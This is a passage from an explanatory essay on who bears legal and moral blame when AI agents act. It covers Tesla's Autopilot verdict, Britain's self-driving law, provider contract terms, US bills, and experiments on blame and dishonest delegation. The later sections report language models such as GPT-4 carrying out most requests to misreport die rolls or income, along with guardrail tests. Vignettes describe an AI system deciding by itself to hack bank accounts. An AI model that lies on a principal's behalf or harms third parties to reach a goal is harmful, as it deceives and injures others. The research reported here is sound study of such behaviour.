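| Company Y is bankrupt | Z collects $40,000 and bears the other $60,000 | Z can still collect $100,000, and the developer and Alice have to cover Company Y's share |

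In the bottom right case, some legal systems divide the missing $60,000 between the developer and Alice in proportion to their fault, which is three to one, so the developer pays $75,000 in total and Alice $25,000. In other systems, whoever Z chose to sue may have to pay Company Y's share as well. Joint and several liability protects victims, but it can be harsh on someone with a small share of the fault and enough money to be worth suing. If Z had been careless too, it would recover less. For example, if it were 20 per cent at fault, it could recover only $80,000 in total.

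England and Singapore generally hold wrongdoers jointly and severally liable when they cause the same loss, while American states vary. English judges set each party's share by considering how blameworthy it was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. A judge or jury could divide liability 60, 30 and 10 per cent even if the assistant had carried out every step of the booking.

### Benavides v. Tesla

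In one of the largest such verdicts, a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, whose driver-assistance system, Autopilot, he was using. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

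In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Florida uses several liability for claims like these, so Tesla didn't have to cover McGee's share of $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The percentages reflected each party's fault, not how much of the driving each had done. Autopilot was steering, while McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury had to compare those failings with McGee's failure to watch the road. Only people and organisations can be at fault, so the jury couldn't assign a share to Autopilot and had to treat any error it made as someone else's fault or no one's.

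The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. A court doesn't divide punitive damages by percentage of fault, since they punish one defendant for its own conduct. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weak by itself, because a company with a third of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation also argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible, which is closer to what the court has to decide.

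Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would make manufacturers adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so the division of fault could still change.

### When the person in the driving seat is immune

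Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest example of a law that reduces a user's responsibility because a machine has taken over. The government can authorise a self-driving feature if a car can use it to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road. While the feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light.

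Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

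A driver's liability depends on whether an authorised feature is driving, not on how much of the journey is automated. For example, a driver might spend 59 minutes of an hour's journey using an assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver has to watch the road. That driver can be prosecuted for what the car did at any time in the hour, despite handling the controls for only one minute. Another driver might use an authorised feature for six minutes of an hour's journey, on a motorway, and drive the rest of the way. That driver is immune for those six minutes.

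The threshold makes sense because the law stops requiring the person to watch the road at the same point that a company whose system has passed a safety test takes over responsibility. It would then be unfair to punish the person for not watching. A system that drives most of the time but needs supervision meets neither condition, however well it drives.

The user-in-charge must still be qualified and fit to drive, so they can't be drunk. If the car asks them to take over, they have a set period to respond, and when it ends they are responsible for the driving again whether or not they have taken the wheel. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance, parking and making sure children wear seat belts.

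The immunity isn't in general use yet. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking an unauthorised feature can drive by itself. Such marketing was part of the complaint about Autopilot.

Nobody has created a comparable scheme for ordinary AI agents. The shop manager may stop checking refunds because the agent has made no mistakes for six months, but no regulator has tested the agent and no company has agreed to answer for its payments. The manager's legal position is closer to that of the driver with the assistance system.

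### What the contracts say

Companies can agree beforehand to change who finally pays. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The documents typically gave users the rights to the code and made them responsible for checking it and for the consequences of using it.

The providers differed in how they limited their own risk. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the amount the user had paid or $100, whichever was greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to indemnify them, or cover their losses, for certain claims. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over its output, unless they had switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

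Treude observes that the terms treat an AI agent's actions as an extension of its user's intent. A programmer who accepts one suggested line therefore has much the same responsibility as one whose agent rewrites a whole program overnight. This rejects the proportional view, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. The terms suited tools that people supervised closely, and Treude doubts whether they suit agents that work largely alone. The study analysed the wording of the terms, not whether courts would enforce them.

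An indemnity can undo a court's division of fault. If Alice had promised to cover any claim against Company Y or the developer, her $10,000 share could become $100,000. Contracts don't bind outsiders, so Z could still sue the companies, but they would then claim the money from Alice. Consumer law offers some protection. In Singapore, for example, the Unfair Contract Terms Act lets a court refuse to enforce an unreasonable indemnity against a consumer. Small businesses generally get less help, although they often have no more power to negotiate than Alice.

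Recent terms for business customers also place liability on the customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under30CEO's *AI Liability* reports, based on other news coverage rather than the contract itself, that from 30 October 2026 Meta's customers must compensate it for claims involving their business agents. In November, OpenAI published business terms that lawyers thought would make customers give up unrelated legal claims. It revised them within days, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, but businesses must still release some claims arising from their own AI agents.

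A supplier may have good reason to limit its liability, because it can't know whether a customer will use its agent to answer questions about coats or to move millions of dollars. But these limits also let the company with the most control over the model take the least responsibility for it. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the end user bears the risk.

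### Bills before Congress

Several American bills would move liability back towards developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, and products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill would also restrict unfair contract terms that waive liability. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that states could keep stronger rules that follow the same principles. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* listed no scheduled vote as of April 2026.

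Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking, on 1 October 2026. Existing federal law generally requires intent to gain unauthorised access, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its AI agent was doing. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know their agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage by hacking.

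An AI agent can't be reckless in the usual legal sense, so courts would need to know whose recklessness the bill means. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has said he wants to hold users liable when they deploy agents recklessly. On that reading, Alice would be safe from liability if she had told her assistant to ask first, and Company Y would have to defend its safeguards. The bill was still pending in November.

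Two other proposals leave more questions open. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help someone in Z's position, but Grande (2026) described it as draft legislation in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would promote technical standards for giving AI agents limited, revocable authority. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability among the open questions, including who is liable when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or follows a planted one.

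President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Courts may act first. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI, one from a nonprofit suing under California's computer-access law and the other from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who also sued Sam Altman personally. In the Tesla appeal, by contrast, Uthmeier's office made arguments that Electrek compares to a failed Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driving systems. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

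### Who can prevent the harm

Liability should compensate victims, but it also affects how careful people are. A common approach in law and economics is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant like Alice's, and each person's assistant has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a stranger a $100,000 loss. That is about ten incidents and $1 million in losses a year. The developer could halve the incidents with a safeguard that costs $200,000 a year. If users are liable, each faces an expected cost of only $10 a year, which wouldn't justify even an hour of supervision, and the developer has no legal reason to pay for the safeguard. If the developer is liable, the safeguard saves it about $500,000 a year in damages, which is more than the safeguard costs.

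The case for developer liability is strongest for faults in the model, because one correction protects everyone. Developers also know the most about how the model behaves. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that AI agents work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If he is right, making users liable for failing to supervise won't prevent much harm.

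Some critics think strict liability would make developers less careful. A senior official at Singapore's government technology agency argues in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that companies lose their incentive to test if the payout is the same whether or not they do. But a more careful company would have fewer incidents to pay for, even though the payout for each would be the same. In the example, a company with the safeguard pays for five break-ins a year instead of ten.

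The objection is stronger when applied to users. If a user tells the assistant to get a place in a class "whatever it takes", and this raises the risk of a break-in to one in 200, the expected loss to strangers is $500 a year. The user could avoid most of that loss by wording the request differently, but has no financial reason to do so if the developer always pays. Letting the developer recover part of the money from reckless users would give them one. This incentive is limited, because someone with $5,000 in savings can't pay $100,000 even if a court orders it.

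Deployers are between users and developers. They choose the agent's task and permissions, they know their customers, and they are usually the easiest party for a victim to identify. If a shop uses an agent to issue refunds, the agent's developer can't know that the shop needs a daily limit of $1,000, but the shop's manager can set one in a minute. However, a deployer can't retrain the model, and a large claim may bankrupt a small deployer. Insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged less for agents with firm spending limits and approval steps.

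The simplest route for a victim like Z would be to claim from the deployer or its insurer, which could then recover money from a developer whose model was defective or a user who was reckless. Britain's rules for automated vehicles already work much like this. IMDA's group discussed a similar arrangement but worried that unlimited liability would keep companies out of the market, because one agent's mistake can spread through many other systems. The group considered capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. Under a one-step limit, Z might be covered while the people whose documents leaked from its servers were not.

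## How delegation affects blame and honesty

The jury in the Tesla case had to decide how much to blame a driver for a crash while a machine was steering. Jurors bring their own sense of blame to such questions, and Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causes often rest on the same intuitions people use outside court. Psychologists have tested those intuitions with stories about AI systems, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people blame a person less when an AI system takes part, and in others they hold the person more responsible. Separate experiments test whether people behave less honestly when they delegate.

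### Ordering a crime and asking for money

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, Henry Brown's AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the first version, Henry is a "malicious user" who tells the system to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack the accounts. In the third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the system sets its own goal. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one version and rated how much Henry and the AI system were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

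Henry's average blame fell from 86.7 when he ordered the hack to 49.7 when the system chose the means, and stayed almost the same, at 49.4, when the system also chose the goal. The system's average blame rose from 47.4 to 73.7 and then changed little, at 73.2.

The proportional view predicts a second fall in blame, because the system also took over the choice of goal. Even the first fall gives the view little support. The AI system does all the hacking in every version, so its share of the execution never changes, but Henry's request changes from a crime to something innocent. He loses control of the means and his criminal intent at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of the two lowered his blame. A version in which Henry wanted the bank's money but left the method open would have helped separate the two effects.

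Participants must have disagreed strongly about how much to blame Henry, even though his average rating was near 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was 31 points in the second version and 35 in the third. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29. Participants also didn't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide between Henry and the system. The two average ratings add up to 134 in the first version and about 123 in the other two.

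### Swapping the human and the AI system

In another study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the bank | Human | AI system | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | AI system | Human | 87 | 57 |
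| Make money quickly | Human | AI system | 50 | 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI system | Human | 94 | 26 |

In each role, the human received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI system for the same thing. The gap was widest for carrying out an explicit order to hack, where the human's blame was 87 and the AI system's was 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse such an order and an AI system as more or less compelled to follow it, though they didn't measure this directly. Some participants may also have found the reversed stories hard to take seriously, because in them the AI system wants money for its own political campaign.

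The last two rows matter most for delegation. When the instruction was vague, participants put most of the blame on whoever decided to hack, human or not. A person who doesn't specify how to do a task can therefore expect less blame than one who orders the crime, but this would probably also be true if they had delegated to another person.

### A careless developer

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who was clearly at fault to the story. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer could have anticipated the failure by running adequate security tests but had not done so. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI system 68 and Henry 36, compared with 50 for Henry in the earlier study, which had no developer.

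The fall in Henry's blame is barely statistically significant, and the two stories differed in other ways. The new story left out his political plans and added that he went grocery shopping while the system ran, although the developer expected users to watch it. If that lapse raised his blame, something else lowered it by more.

In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer knew from tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Henry received a blame score of 88, almost the same as in the version without the developer, and the developer received 78. The developer's negligence did not help Henry, who meant to steal, though pointing to someone else's negligence may help a user who meant no harm.

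Carro and Lagnado think these results are evidence against the existence of responsibility gaps, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI system had chosen the crime. But the developer in this story broke industry standards, so a human was clearly at fault. The results don't show whom people would blame if the developer had tested carefully and Henry had watched the screen.

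In the last study, the story split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry made the same vague request as before, but his blame fell to 28. The language model received 70 and the tool 79. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over more parties when the story named more of them, much as the manager's share under the Shapley value shrinks if each of the refund agent's steps counts as a separate party.

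### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that people hold a human more responsible when the human works with an AI system than with another person. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans in a team with either an AI system or a second employee. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't specify which member had made it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the first employee was, and in some versions of the story that employee was the participant.

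| Participants | Mistake | Human being judged | With a human colleague | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 602 | Falsified client information | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 296 | Loans clients couldn't repay | Participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
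| (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 13 points higher on average when an AI system was involved. (The paper's summary gives the largest gap as 14 points, which doesn't match the averages in its text.) The effect was about as large for a filing error as for fraud. It also appeared when participants judged themselves, although people usually try to shift blame for a mistake onto someone else.

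Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to be to choose their own actions. People may see an AI system as working within instructions and limits set by others, and conclude that any real discretion lay with the human. Participants in the second study rated the human as much more autonomous than an AI teammate, but rated two human employees as nearly equal. A statistical analysis attributed 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average effect to this difference and left the rest unexplained.

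That analysis doesn't prove that perceived autonomy caused the judgements. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility, on similar sliders between the same two parties, so they may have repeated their first answer. Changing the AI system's autonomy in the story would be a better test. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested two other explanations. Participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how much responsibility they gave the human. Working with AI also didn't make them feel less valuable as employees.

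The sliders in the last three studies create a further problem. One end stood for the human and the other for the teammate, so any responsibility that didn't go to the AI system had to go to the human. Participants who thought software couldn't be responsible for anything had no way to blame the bank or the software's developer. A minority with that opinion could produce most of the effect. If 30 per cent of participants gave the human all of the responsibility and the rest divided it equally, the average would be 65 and the standard deviation 23. The actual figures for the falsified documents were 64.6 and 22.7. Other patterns could give the same figures, but participants needn't all have shifted a little blame towards the human.

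The first study used a slider from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which doesn't force a split in the same way. It also produced the smallest effect, 7 points. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister any of the four studies, meaning they didn't publish their analysis plans before collecting the data. All the participants were imagining a bank job, and a real loan officer who could lose her job might be less willing to accept blame.

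### Drivers and their assistants

In experiments on automated vehicles, people often blame the human less than the system. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies that found this, by Franklin and others in 2021 and Mei and others in 2025. A self-driving car makes the choice that leads to the crash, as the AI system does when it decides to hack a bank.

People can also hold a driver less responsible when an AI system only gives advice. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments about a driver with a warning system. The driver always controlled the car, and the system only gave spoken advice or vibrated the steering wheel. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver's responsibility for a crash 28 points lower if the AI assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant's responsibility 47 points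 higher. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant.

Being active raised the assistant's responsibility rating far more when the driver avoided a crash. Participants then rated an active assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. They gave it credit more readily than blame, even though they also described it as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

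In the second experiment, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and described an ordinary mechanical warning system. Participants held this tool no more responsible for a crash when it was active than when it was inactive, so the label clearly affects how people judge the assistant. Its effect on how they judge the driver is less clear. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the mechanical tool was active, compared with 28 points lower when the AI assistant was active. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but this experiment had half as many participants as the one about crashes with AI, so people may still excuse a driver slightly for relying on any warning system.

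### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. Longin and colleagues compare a driver who has an active AI assistant with one who doesn't. Nyilasy and colleagues compare an employee who has an AI teammate with one who has a human teammate. Both results could be correct if people who act alone get the most blame, those who work with an AI system get slightly less, and those who work with another person get the least. None of these experiments compared all three arrangements, but Carro and Lagnado's role swap fits this order, since a human got more blame than an AI system for doing the same thing.

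The stories also give participants different information about the cause. Carro and Lagnado tell participants that the AI system chose to hack the bank. Nyilasy and colleagues leave the cause open, so participants have to rely on their general expectations of humans and AI systems. Douer and Meyer's students, who felt less responsible when a better system helped them, had watched the system work over 100 trials. A bank employee might likewise take less responsibility if the audit traced the mistake to the AI system.

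The way participants answer also matters. Separate scales let them give both Henry and his AI system a lot of blame, and they did. On a single slider, giving one party more blame means giving the other less. Subject matter may also affect blame. Carro and Lagnado mention an agriculture study in which people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision, and a health care study in which they blamed the two similarly.

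For the shop manager, this means customers' reactions to a wrong refund will depend on what they learn. If they hear only that "the manager and an AI agent" handled the claim, they may assume the manager made the real decision. If they hear that the agent confused two surnames by itself, they will probably blame the manager less, even though the manager did the same thing in both cases.

### Reporting the roll of a die

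Delegation could also change how the person delegating behaves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In most of them, participants saw the roll of a die, reported the number and earned that many cents, so they could cheat by reporting a higher number. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

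In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it for them. Of those who used the program, some wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". Others chose whether the program would learn from honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest example reports. The rest set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

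| Who reported, and how | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | 95% |
| Program following rules | Write a rule that gives a false number | About 75% |
| Program learning from examples | Choose dishonest examples | About 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | 12–16% |

The range in the last row covers two studies and comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. In the second study, about 600 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as dishonest as the people in the first study who were required to delegate.

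Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. A person can't avoid noticing the lie when they write "if the roll is 1, report 6", but if they turn a dial towards profit and the program misreports the roll, they can tell themselves that they only set a priority.

The dial makes cheating look more common than the other methods do, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Participants who moved it one step towards profit counted as partial cheats, although they may not have thought of it as lying. About 14 per cent of participants were honest, which is the share that random choices would have produced, but the choices weren't random. According to the institute's summary, between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could, whereas random choices would have put only 14 per cent at that end.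 Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the dial and when they measured the size of the false reports.

Honesty fell from 95 to about 75 per cent even when participants had to write out each false number, so deniability can't explain the whole decline. The researchers hadn't expected this drop. Writing a rule once may feel different from telling ten separate lies, or it may matter that the program, not the participant, submits the false report.

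### Asking an agent to cheat

In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for written rules and far below the figure for the dial. It is probably a better guide than the dial figure to how people use AI agents at present, because people usually give them written instructions. Participants were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans.

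Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and the human agents 42 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted, so they gave up money by refusing. When the researchers switched the two sets of instructions, the results were much the same, so the wording didn't explain the difference.

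Delegating to a machine could therefore lead to more fraud even if people don't become any less honest. In this study, 55 of the 390 participants asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. At the rates above, human agents would have carried out about 23 of those requests and GPT-4 about 51.

A fourth study repeated the comparison using a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and human agents carried out 26 per cent. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a familiar rule such as paying tax makes language models more cautious.

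Principals can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest agent. In an additional experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A business that compares suppliers of AI agents only by how much money each one saves could choose a dishonest agent without meaning to.

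### Guardrails

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a reminder would stop four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) from cheating. Without a reminder, Llama complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three complied with 98 per cent.

The researchers tried three messages. A general one reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one called inaccurate reporting of die rolls a form of dishonesty. The third banned misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the participant's request.

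The ban worked best at the end of the request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the six combinations, but the other three models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end. In the tax task, the weaker messages also worked fairly well at the end of the request, except with Llama.

This is discouraging for developers, who would prefer one general rule that covers every task, but more useful for an honest principal, who can write the ban into the agent's instructions. For example, a shop manager who tells a refund agent to keep costs down can add the line "never refuse a valid claim or misstate the return policy." A dishonest principal won't add that line, so the company that runs the agent would have to.

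All four models appeared in 2023 or 2024, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The paper's second study repeated its first, and the tax study confirmed the main difference between humans and machines. But the exact compliance rates apply only to those four models, and only new tests could show whether current agents refuse more often. The findings about principals are less likely to be out of date because they concern human behaviour.

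### Delegating to avoid punishment

Long before these experiments, people could avoid blame by leaving a decision to someone else. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this without machines in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In groups of four, one player could divide some money fairly, divide it unfairly in favour of themselves and a second player, or let the second player choose. The other two could then pay to punish them.

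Delegating reduced the first player's punishment. When the first player chose the unfair division, most of the punishment fell on that player, but when the first player delegated and the second player made the same choice, most of it fell on the second player. People also delegated to avoid punishment, doing so more often when the losers could punish them than when they couldn't.

Part of this may carry over to AI agents. Henry received much less blame when he let his AI system choose the means, and Köbis's participants cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the lying to a program. These results suggest that vague instructions are tempting because they make cheating feel more acceptable and may protect the person from blame.

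However, no participant in these studies was in quite that position. Henry's request was innocent, and observers were told explicitly that he hadn't asked for a crime. They might judge him much more harshly if they thought he had kept his request vague on purpose. In the die-roll task, nobody was there to punish cheating, so participants were probably protecting their opinion of themselves.

The second study by Köbis and colleagues also gives some evidence against deliberate blame-shifting. They predicted that more people would delegate if the program learned from examples or pursued a goal, because these methods made cheating easier to deny. But about half of participants delegated, whichever method was on offer. In the later studies, after trying the tasks both ways, 74 per cent said they would rather do the work themselves next time. People took advantage of vague instructions once they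 had them, but didn't seem to seek them out. They may do so when the gain is more than 25 cents and someone is likely to complain.

Delegating to an AI agent rather than a person also changes who can be punished. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the losers could punish a second player who had chosen to treat them unfairly, because that player had money to lose. An AI agent has no money to take. If people direct their anger at the agent, as Carro and Lagnado's participants partly did, the person who set the goal may go unpunished, with no one punished in their place.

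### The blame people assign and the blame people deserve

These experiments measure what people think about blame, and some of the results suggest that people are wrong. Henry's blame rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story described his AI system as two parts, although he had made the same request with the same knowledge. If the first rating was fair, the second was too low, because a company's choice of software design can't make its users less blameworthy.

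The bank employees have the opposite problem: on average, participants held the human more responsible when the other team member was an AI system, even though the story gave them no reason to think the human had made the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues think this could be useful if it prevents responsibility gaps, but warn that it could also lead to unfair blame and burnout. The added blame could easily turn a loan officer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

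Even Strawson's followers usually require a reaction to be fitting, and an average rating can't show that it is, especially when participants disagree as widely as they did about Henry. But the experiments can help identify reasons worth examining. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have cared a great deal about intention. Intention is a good reason to blame Henry less when he only asks for money, and it would be just as good a reason if he had asked a human assistant.

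The findings are more directly useful for predicting how people will behave. A lawyer defending a user might describe the AI system in as many parts as possible, and a developer's lawyer might keep calling the user the system's "supervisor". Judges can limit the effect of these descriptions by directing jurors to each party's duties and what each could have foreseen.

The die-roll experiments help show how much blame people deserve because they show what some participants knew. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what the program would do after learning from each set of examples, and the most common predictions were correct. Anyone who chose the completely dishonest examples could therefore foresee the false reports nearly as well as someone who typed them. They chose the same lie for the same few cents, although they may have felt less dishonest and an observer might have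 blamed them less.
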